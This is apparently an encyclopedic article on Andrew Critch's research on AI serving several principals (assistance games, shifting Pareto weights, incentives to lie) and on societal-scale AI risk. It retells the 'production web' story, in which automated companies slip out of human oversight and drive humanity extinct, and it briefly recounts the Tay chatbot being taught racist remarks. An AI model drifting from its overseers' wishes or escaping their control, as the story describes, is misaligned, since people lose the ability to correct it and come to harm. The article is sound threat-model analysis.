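# Andrew Critch's Berkeley research on AI with several principals and on societal-scale risks

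## An AI that serves several people: the background to Critch's Berkeley work

Andrew Critch is a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2017 he has worked, often with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on two connected problems: how one AI system should act for several people who disagree, and how AI can harm a whole society without any person or system intending it. Moral philosophers, voting theorists and economists studied group decisions long before anyone built an AI system. Critch studied the case in which a machine with more than one owner makes many decisions in sequence and learns between them.

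Critch finished a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 2013 and later spent a year as an algorithmic stock trader in New York. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the theory of safe advanced AI. He then worked full-time until 2021 at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded in 2016. Since April 2022 he has spent about one day a week there and most of his time running a company. CHAI's *Our People* page still lists him as a part-time research scientist interested in easing races between companies and nations to develop AI.

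### The model with one human and one machine

CHAI's research starts from a criticism of what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it even if they specified it wrongly. His example is a social media system that maximizes "engagement" and pushes its users toward extremes. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, set out a replacement in which the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is uncertain what that future is and treats people's behavior as evidence of what they prefer.

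In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave these principles a mathematical form, now known as the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and both earn the human's reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that only the human can see. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible values of θ and revises them as it watches the human act. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, and no designer has to program either behavior.

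In their worked example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot at first considers every value of θ equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, and the robot knows this. If the robot sees two staples, it estimates θ as one sixth, the average of the remaining values. It then makes 90 staples, because it expects them to be worth 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

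A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them. A robot that assumed the human was working as if alone would infer only that θ was below one half, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in the best joint strategy the human makes one of each for every θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have reason to act differently, and with only one human the change helps both players.

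Researchers have since made the one-human game work at scale. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft that can handle more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the framework to language-model assistants that must choose between asking a question and acting immediately.

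None of this settles whose reward the machine should maximize when it has several users. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a group whose members may have competing objectives to later work. Russell describes the one-human game as a model of the human race and its machines, with each side treated as a single unit, and acknowledges that complications arise when there are many humans and many machines. Better learning does not remove these complications, because a machine could know every user's preferences exactly and still have two users who want opposite things.

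### Counting the humans and the machines

Critch and David Krueger named these cases in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They describe using an AI system as delegating a task to it, and they name each situation by the number of humans and then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one human uses one system, as in the assistance game. In single/multi delegation, one human uses several systems. In multi/single delegation, several humans share one system, as when a committee oversees it or two companies own it. In multi/multi delegation, several humans use several systems, as when rival firms run trading algorithms on a stock market.

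The "single human" in these terms can be an institution, provided its members agree closely enough for the system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when that holds. For example, a system may be able to treat a government as one person during treaty negotiations but not during an election.

They expect that single/single delegation to a powerful system would not last long. Outsiders would want a share of the control, and the creators might disagree over how to use the system because they had not settled the question while success was still uncertain. In either case, the system would have several people to serve instead of one. The number of machines would grow too, since the creators could earn money by selling copies and other research groups would try to reproduce the system.

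Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides of whether anyone needs to prepare for this in advance. Governments have coordinated on dangerous technology before. The Montreal Protocol, which banned a class of ozone-destroying chemicals, came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms threw the stock market into sudden turmoil. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which precedent AI will follow and argue for technical preparation as a precaution. That is a judgment about prudence, and a reader who trusts institutions to adapt in time could accept all their facts and still give the work lower priority.

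Critch was blunter in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post from the same year. He gave ten research areas scores, which he called subjective, for how much they help prevent catastrophes comparable to human extinction. Preference learning, the single/single area closest to the assistance game, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, a multi/single area that studies algorithms for group decisions, got 7. The number of people involved does not explain every score. He also classed interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, as single/single, but gave it 8. Still, his main worry was that success with one human and one system would not be enough to keep humanity safe, a view that he and Russell later applied to harm across a whole society.

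### Sharing a system or racing to build two

From the start, Critch had a practical reason to study the multi/single case. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks the reader to imagine two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. He also gives the example of a couple buying a household robot. In both cases, the machine will have to strike compromises between its owners. If they cannot agree beforehand on how it will do so, each may prefer a separate machine. The couple would then quarrel through two robots, and the nations could enter an arms race that leaves each side less time to make sure its own system is safe.

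Critch points out that the philosophical question of whose values a shared AI system ought to serve is moot if the parties never build one. A good compromise must therefore appeal to each party more than acting alone. He also expects that hard or complicated bargaining will make the parties more likely to break off talks, so he set out to make the bargaining easier.

MIRI gave another reason to share in its January 2017 announcement *New paper*. If it is very hard to make an advanced AI system do what its makers want, then whose values the system serves matters much less than whether it serves anyone's. A race would then be a mistake even for the likely winner. But developers disagree about how hard the problem is, and those who think it is easy will not be persuaded by this argument. MIRI hoped that formal methods for settling disagreements would give them a clearer incentive to cooperate.

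Critch and Krueger later made avoiding races through shared control an explicit research objective. The obstacles they listed include antitrust law, which limits how far competing companies may cooperate, and the risk that institutions that govern a system together may collude against the public or talk themselves into a false consensus.

Another difficulty is that Critch assumes, in the 2017 paper, that all parties know which policy the machine will follow. A formula for fair compromise removes one reason to race, but rivals who cannot check that the machine follows it still have reason to race. The strength of the case for sharing therefore depends on how much of the pressure to race comes from failed bargaining and how much from distrust.

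### Harsanyi's theorem and the fixed weight

Parties bargaining over a machine's behavior need an exact description of it. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) call these parties principals, meaning the people, companies or states the system acts for. Each principal has a utility function, which assigns a number to every way events could unfold, with higher numbers for those the principal prefers. Each also has a prior, the probabilities the principal assigns before the system has observed anything.

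The system follows a policy, a rule that determines what it will do after any history of observations and actions. Each principal rates a policy by its expected utility, the average utility of the policy's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable that principal thinks each outcome is. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another.

Critch and Russell describe the machine's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions by an agent that sees only part of the state of its world. At each step, the agent receives an observation that gives partial information about the state, then picks an action. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. They write one POMDP for each principal. These POMDPs may differ in their probabilities and utilities,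 but they must have the same available actions, possible observations and number of steps, because those belong to the one machine.

The economist John Harsanyi found the classic rule for combining utilities in 1955. He proved that if a group and all its members rank gambles by expected utility, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. In Critch's setting, this means that if two principals have the same beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy maximizes the expected value of w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities and w is a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same at every step.

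Harsanyi took the theorem as a new foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximize total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen replied that the theorem was hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). One difficulty is that the theorem's utilities represent how people rank gambles, which need not measure how well their lives go. Critch's use of the theorem does not depend on who is right, because he treats the weights as something for the principals to negotiate.

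A small example shows the rule at work. Two towns share an automated controller for a reservoir. The farming town needs water in a dry summer, and the river town floods in a wet one if the reservoir is full. Both believe that the chance of a dry summer is 40%. In spring the controller has four options, with these utilities:

| Action | Farming town, dry | Farming town, wet | Farming town, expected | River town, dry | River town, wet | River town, expected |
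|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Lower to half, slowly | 15 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Empty | 0 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lower to half, in one surge | 13 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 8 | 12 |

Let w be the farming town's weight. Keeping the reservoir full then scores 20w + 8(1 − w), or 8 + 12w. Lowering it slowly scores 14 + 4w, and emptying it scores 20 − 8w. The controller therefore empties the reservoir if w is below 0.5, lowers it slowly if w is between 0.5 and 0.75, and keeps it full if w is higher. Whatever the weight, the controller never chooses the surge, which scores 12 + 4w and is worse for both towns than the slow release.

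Weights are enough for a geometric reason. Each action is a point on a graph, with the farming town's expected utility on one axis and the river town's on the other. The controller may also choose between actions at random, which adds every point on the straight lines between them, so the available points fill a shape without dents. Any point on the outer edge, where one town can gain only at the other's expense, is as far as the shape extends in some direction, and the weights specify that direction. When w is exactly 0.5, slow release and emptying tie at 16, and any lottery between the two is equally good.

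The theorem does not determine which w to choose. Setting w at 1 ignores the river town and is still Pareto optimal, though Critch observes that two nations would be unlikely to agree to such an extreme. Once the towns settle on a weight, they never need to revisit it, provided they agreed about the weather from the beginning. Suppose they choose 0.6. The controller then plans a slow release, which scores 16.4 against 15.2 for keeping the reservoir full. If a forecast then raises both towns' estimate of the chance of a dry summer to 80%, keeping the reservoir full scores 18.4 and the slow release 16.8, so the controller keeps the water, with the weight still at 0.6. When principals hold different beliefs, however, a fixed weight can leave both of them worse off than they need to be.

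## 2017–2020: how one AI should serve principals who disagree

### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell use an example about a cake to show what goes wrong with a fixed weight. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake and decide who gets it. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what color it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither has changed their mind.

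The robot could cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, and Bob, who thinks green is the likely color, also expects 27. Both therefore prefer it to an even split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of its owners' utilities cannot carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), whatever the color. If r is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If r is higher, Alice always gets all of it, and if r is lower, Bob does. At exactly two thirds, splitting ties with giving Alice everything, so the robot could let the color break the tie. But Bob would then never get more than half,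 so his expected utility could not exceed 20. Alice has the same problem at one third, so no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

### How the weights move

The theorem that Critch published in 2017, first alone and then with Russell, lets the weights change as the machine learns. Each principal has a starting weight. At every step, the agent multiplies that weight by the probability that the principal's prior gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given the actions it took. It then chooses the action that maximizes

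w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂],

where E₁ and E₂ are expectations according to each principal's own updated beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows this rule at every step for some pair of starting weights.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5. Splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. If it is green, the numbers are reversed and Bob gets it. The same bet results whenever Alice's starting weight is between about 0.18 and 0.82.

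The proof treats the owners' disagreement as a single agent's uncertainty. Before the agent acts, each policy has one expected utility by Alice's beliefs and another by Bob's. The geometric argument behind Harsanyi's theorem still applies to these pairs of numbers, so a Pareto optimal policy maximizes w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂] for some weights that add up to 1. This sum is also the policy's expected payoff in a combined world that begins with the toss of a hidden, weighted coin. With probability w₁, the agent faces Alice's POMDP, in which events follow her beliefs and the payoff is her utility. With probability w₂, it faces Bob's. The Pareto optimal policies are therefore the ones that are best for a single agent in the combined world.

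That agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin selected Alice's world is proportional to w₁ times the probability of the observations in her world. The best action at each point maximizes the expected payoff under these updated probabilities, which is the rule in the theorem. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's, with fixed weights.

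Critch calls the result counterintuitive because the machine gives more weight to what the better predictor wants, not only to that person's predictions. He explains the shift as the settling of a bet between the principals. If they could still make a bet through the machine that both would welcome, its policy is not yet Pareto optimal. Principals who reject the shifting weights therefore give up deals that both of them prefer.

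The result depends on the principals knowing one another's beliefs and still disagreeing. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she should want to learn from him before she bets against him. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information, but he leaves the terms of that trade to later work.

### The frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the framework on a small scale in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They used FrozenLake, a standard simulation in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal, and added a second goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighboring square. The researchers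 computed a policy with an approximate method that works out good actions for a sample of 331 possible beliefs.

In one run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set out toward goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 at frame 9, after eight successful moves in a row. Principal 1 had assigned those eight successes a probability of 1, while Principal 2 had assigned them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so Principal 2's weight relative to Principal 1's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value.

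In the other run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to 0 and the agent went to goal 2. Under this rule, a weight of 0 stays at 0, so a principal who is completely certain of something loses all future influence if it turns out to be false.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how each run would look to the principal who was losing. At each point along the route, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times under that principal's beliefs about the world and averaged the rewards. Principal 2 would have stayed optimistic until the agent turned at frame 9, when the estimate dropped sharply. Principal 1 would have lost hope at the first slip.

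At that point, Desai and colleagues note, the losing party may be "tempted to end cooperation". The theorem does not cover this, because it compares policies before the agent acts and assumes that the agent will follow the chosen one to the end. Critch and Russell had already added the condition that principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. A couple with a household robot can perhaps rely on a court to enforce the contract, but two rival states may have nobody to enforce theirs, and the state that has just lost influence over a powerful system has the most reason to break it.

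### When both sides cannot be right

Alice's and Bob's expectations of 27 cannot both be accurate. If the real chance of a red cake is 50%, the bet is worth 15 to each of them, less than the 20 each would get from the split. The bet produces a lower total than the split whatever the chance of red, because giving one person the whole cake is worth 30, while giving each person half is worth 40 in total.

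Economists had objected to this kind of agreement long before Critch's theorem. Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997, that a shared preference has no moral force when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He called such agreement spurious unanimity. Even if Alice and Bob are both rational and have thought carefully, an observer who knows their reasons has no good ground for recommending the bet.

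*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the objection to the choice of a decision rule. In the paper's example, supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds voting rule because each group believes that more than two thirds of the voters share its view. They agree on the rule only because at least one group has overestimated its support.

Unlike a bet, an ordinary exchange doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, a swap benefits both. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test to separate the two cases. A deal counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is also some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The test allows many deals between people who disagree. For example, an inventor who gives her start-up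 a 90% chance of success can sell half the profits to an investor who gives it 30%, because both would still want the sale if the investor also put the chance at 90%.

The cake bet fails the test because no shared belief about the chance of red would lead both Alice and Bob to prefer the bet to the split. Alice would prefer it only if the chance were above two thirds, and Bob only if it were below one third.

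However, it may be hard to ban such bets consistently. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who wants to block trades that rest on disagreement. The regulator should permit any trade between people with identical beliefs, as well as several unrelated trades of that kind made together. If the regulator permits two unrelated trades together, it should also permit either one alone. According to the paper, the only policy meeting all these conditions is to permit everything.

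*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes another, older obstacle to giving a group one coherent set of preferences. Earlier proofs showed that if people's beliefs differ, a group that maximizes expected utility with one set of beliefs and one utility function can respect every unanimous preference only by making someone a dictator. The paper extends this result to a wider class of group preferences. Critch's agent avoids the original result because it keeps its owners' beliefs separate, using Alice's beliefs to calculate Alice's expected utility and Bob's beliefs to calculate Bob's. This also leads it to accept spurious bets.

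How much the objection matters depends on what the principals would do without the bet. If Alice and Bob each expect less than 20 from owning separate robots, an even split is enough to get them to share one, and the bet only exposes them to a worse result. If each expects 24, both will refuse the split but accept the bet. Nations overconfident about winning a race could be in that position. Critch's rule is most useful for bringing such parties to an agreement, which it does by offering them something at least one of them overvalues.

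Critch later acknowledged the problem in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper on risks to society as a whole. Critch and Russell describe a mediator who can close a deal by proposing terms that are terrible for Bob in a way he cannot see in advance. If the mediator avoids such terms, Bob may leave the negotiation. They conclude that there is sometimes a trade-off between a deal that looks good to both parties and one that treats them equitably over time. In their view, the only way to remove this trade-off is to eliminate the difference in beliefs.

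### Reporting a belief one does not hold

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published three reviews of the paper by Desai, Critch and Russell. One reviewer wanted more experiments, including some in which the agent could not see the whole state of its world, a case the theory covers. Another called the work "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would accept its results, writing that in practice they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that favors somebody else. This reviewer also doubted that principals would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough for the machine to use.

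The third reviewer objected to the name "reinforcement learning", since the agent plans from models it has from the start and does not learn from rewards by trial and error. But the reviewer also saw an advantage in how the agent rewards accurate predictions, because this gives the principals a reason to provide an honest model and "eliminates the problem of cheating".

The cake example shows that this is wrong, although the calculation appears in neither the papers nor the reviews. Suppose Alice believes that red is 90% likely but tells the robot 50%. Bob reports his beliefs honestly, and both start with weights of 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.25 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 7.5 and splitting it scores 6, so she still gets all of it. If the cake is green, Alice's weight becomes 0.25 and Bob's becomes 0.45. Giving Bob the whole cake scores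 13.5 and splitting it scores 14, so Alice gets half.

By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she is honest. She had more weight than she needed if the cake was red, and her false report moves some of it to the case where the cake is green. Bob expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18. He has the same reason to lie, and if both report 50%, the robot always splits the cake.

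| What they report | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 27 | 27 |
| Only Alice reports 50% | 29 | 18 |
| Only Bob reports 50% | 18 | 29 |
| Both report 50% | 20 | 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by lying whatever the other does, yet by their own beliefs both end up worse off than if both had been honest. If the real chance of red is 50%, though, both are better off for having lied, since the split is worth 20 to each and the honest bet only 15.

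In 2017, Critch had already listed honest reporting among the problems his theorem left open, noting that principals might misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal. The theorem describes the best policies when the machine already knows the principals' beliefs and utilities, but it gives the principals no reason to reveal them.

### Demonstrations as ballots

Critch later returned to the question of whether principals will be honest, using a different model. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extended the assistance game to several humans with different preferences. In the paper's main version, each person demonstrates a task once. The robot infers what each person values and then acts to maximize the sum of their rewards. Each person wants the robot to favor them over the others, so unlike in the one-human game, each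 has a reason to mislead it about what they want.

A demonstration then works like a ballot, so a result about voting applies. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that almost every method of group choice is open to strategic behavior. If everyone always has a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do, the method must allow only two outcomes, let a single person choose from a menu, or be a lottery over methods of these kinds. Few groups would accept such a method for a machine they share.

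Fickinger and colleagues showed that working out how to cheat takes a manageable amount of computation for a common family of learning methods. These methods describe each demonstration by its features, such as how long the person spent in each part of a room, and look for behavior that matches the average features of all the demonstrations. Suppose Alice wants the robot to spend 60 minutes in the kitchen and Bob demonstrates 40. Alice can demonstrate 80, and the average will be 60. A cheat has to find the possible demonstration that brings the average closest to their own ideal. Fickinger and colleagues reduced this to a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In a small grid world, their program found the best dishonest demonstration very quickly.

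Fickinger and colleagues give a real-world example, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme material. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where anyone who wrote such remarks would have faced consequences.

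The proposed remedy is for the robot to learn from actions that matter to the person who takes them. β measures how much a person cares about the direct results of the demonstration, compared with the robot's later behavior. At β = 0, a person loses nothing by giving a dishonest demonstration. As β rises, people give up more of what they want when they pretend to want something else.

For example, suppose three people vote on three options. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people have voted for the second and third options. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, settled by a random draw, with an expected value of one third. Voting for the second option makes it win and yields 0.4. If β is 1, the voter also receives the value of the option they vote for, so an honest vote yields 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a vote for the second option yields 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.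 Fickinger and colleagues calculated that one third of all possible sets of values give a voter a reason to vote strategically in some situation when β is 0, but only one ninth do when β is 1.

They also proved that a large enough β removes the incentive. They state that any β above M is enough if rewards are whole numbers no greater than M. That holds for one-step tasks, but the bound is too low for longer ones, because M limits the reward for a single step while people care about the total. For example, if a task has ten steps worth 0 or 1 each, then M is 1, and β could be 2. A lie that loses one point in the demonstration would have a weighted loss of 2, but it could raise the value of the robot's behavior from 0 to 10. With T steps, β must exceed M × T to rule out every such case.

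Honest demonstrations also leave out information that the robot needs. Suppose two people value three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it because it is nobody's favorite. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot work with each person repeatedly and reward only choices that the person has not made before, which gradually reveals that person's full ranking. They prove that, with k possible actions, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(k log k) times the total this method achieves.

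In their grid world, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100, meaning that the direct results of the demonstration had to matter far more than anything the robot would do afterward. That may be true of colleagues who teach an office assistant while doing their own work, but it is much less true of people who rate a chatbot's answers, since a rating usually affects the rater mainly through the chatbot. For the two nations in Critch's original example, β would be close to zero, because the reason to share a very powerful system is that its later actions will matter more than anything its owners do while teaching it.

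## 2021–2022: harm from many AI systems that no one intends

Principals who cannot agree to share an AI system may each run their own. Critch and Krueger had called this case multi/multi delegation, and Critch took it up in the post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, he tells several stories in which humanity goes extinct, though no single person or AI system is the main cause.

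### The production web

The first story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyzes a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that let it do so outcompete the others, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even the CEO.

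The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest, and they begin to trade mostly with one another. Suppliers of materials, construction and electricity trade with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together these companies can operate without outside input, and Critch calls their network the production web. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrading itself. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

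At first people benefit because the companies sell them many goods very cheaply. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. The courts offer little help because antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and prices are low. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies still serve people or merely keep them content.

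People depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories by the time they are sure that the companies' goals threaten human survival. The companies keep using up things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

### A pattern that persists whoever carries it out

Critch retells the story with different details, but every version ends in extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must do the same or fall behind. A faster version begins with automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency, and within two years they are covering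 the Earth with factories.

Critch calls what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, a pattern that tends to persist whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

Competition keeps the production web going. A company that automates slowly loses business to faster ones, so persuading one company to be careful changes little. Critch applies the same idea to war by imagining two countries that deter each other with threats of annihilation, until one country's detection system raises a false alarm. The result is the same whether a machine retaliates automatically or officers retaliate because they have orders to trust the machine.

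Critch sees two kinds of remedy. Designers can give each AI system a strong preference against sidelining humans, or societies can reduce the competitive pressure and set up more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He considers both valuable and probably necessary. He also thinks some robust processes are good, and supports a proposal for a market where regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

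The stories illustrate the idea but do not show that the process is robust, because Critch chose how each one ends. One reader of the post pointed out that the stories all assume a large part of the economy will always adopt the most efficient option. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may resist change.

### Why would an aligned company stop serving its owners?

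Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, raised a different objection in a long exchange under the post. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate and invest, but argued that a company aligned with its shareholders could do all that and then give them the proceeds. He asked when and why the company would stop benefiting its shareholders if every machine in it aimed to benefit them. He said an aligned automated CEO would also warn the board of a coming disaster, and would work to secure food and oxygen if people were running out.

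Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He warned against treating a number close to 1 as 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. In his account, a company's board at first meets regularly with the automated CEO to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the CEO to go ahead without them, even if the CEO warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement to do so, partly because of antitrust law. Critch therefore describes the disaster as a failure of bargaining.

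Christiano considers a system that drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking a standard example of misalignment, so part of the dispute is about what "misalignment" means. The two also disagree about how much a company would give up by continuing to serve human values. Christiano thought it would give up very little. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests only 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is smaller, about a third.

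Critch expected small advantages to add up to large ones. He imagined a subculture in one country that puts efficiency ahead of human values, gains influence and finds imitators in a rival country. The productive sectors of the two societies then cooperate so well that they overwhelm both societies. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers, for example, would cooperate better than their countries do. He argued that a firm that gave away its know-how would lose to one that sold it. Critch suggested that fast negotiators might agree to charge each other less, but he left the larger question for a later post.

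In 2023, Critch and Russell retold the story in *TASRA* as an illustration in a wider classification of risks. They changed the companies' goal from, loosely, "maximizing production" in the 2021 version to a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. This answers part of Christiano's objection, because managers already pursue these things and it is easy to see how software could too. But it does not explain how the shareholders lose control of the profits. A company that expands for size or status at its owners' expense is misaligned with them, which was Christiano's point about the first version.

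### Would solving alignment also solve cooperation?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, agreed with Christiano that the machines in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. She accepted that AIs aligned with different users might still get in each other's way, but argued that a user with an aligned AI could ask it to design a more cooperative one. Even uncooperative AIs would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw some chance that others would do the same. She called for more research but thought it plausible that solving alignment for each user would be enough.

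The researcher Carl Shulman similarly argued that a few powerful states could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell those states' leaders that they would otherwise die with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He personally estimated the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

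The main question is whether machines that each serve their own user well would also cooperate with one another. Suppose two boards must decide whether to keep their meetings with their automated CEOs. If both keep them, each board gets 2. If both drop them, each gets 1. If only one drops them, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Alice and Bob's choice of what to tell the robot, so both boards drop the meetings and get 1, even if each CEO faithfully carries out its board's decision.

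Christiano and Kosoy could answer that a sufficiently aligned CEO would need no meetings, so the boards would face no such choice, or that the two CEOs could negotiate a deal their boards could not reach alone. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, observed that the story requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. The production web is therefore weak evidence that well-aligned machines could destroy humanity by themselves. It is a better argument for working on both problems, since nobody knows which will be easier to fix.

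### Programs that read each other's code

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied one way machines could reach such a deal. They considered programs that face a choice like the boards' and can read each other's source code before deciding, an area called open-source game theory. It may also apply to institutions that can inspect one another, such as companies that read each other's bylaws.

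Each program searches for a mathematical proof of what the other will do by checking every text up to k characters long. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, while DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. If k is ten, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. If k is a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

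When k is large, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other while two copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though CUPOD looks more cooperative and never defects against a program that cooperates. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of DUPOC would do, and about 95% guessed that they would defect. The usual reasoning was that each copy would have to prove that the other could prove that the first could prove something, and so on forever, so both searches would run out and both programs would defect by default.

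But a proof can avoid this endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. Take the sentence "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will both cooperate," and call it S. The argument for two copies of DUPOC has four steps:

1. Suppose the programs can verify S. They can then also verify that they have done so.
2. These two facts together prove that both programs will cooperate, and a DUPOC that finds such a proof does cooperate.
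3. So if the programs can verify S, they will both cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so S is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of S. If k is large enough, the programs can find the proof it leads to, and they cooperate.

This follows from Critch's earlier extension of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to reasoners with limited resources. The same argument shows that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because CUPOD defects when it finds a proof that the other program will defect. In each case, the prediction that the program tries to prove is self-fulfilling, so the search succeeds and the program never takes its default action.

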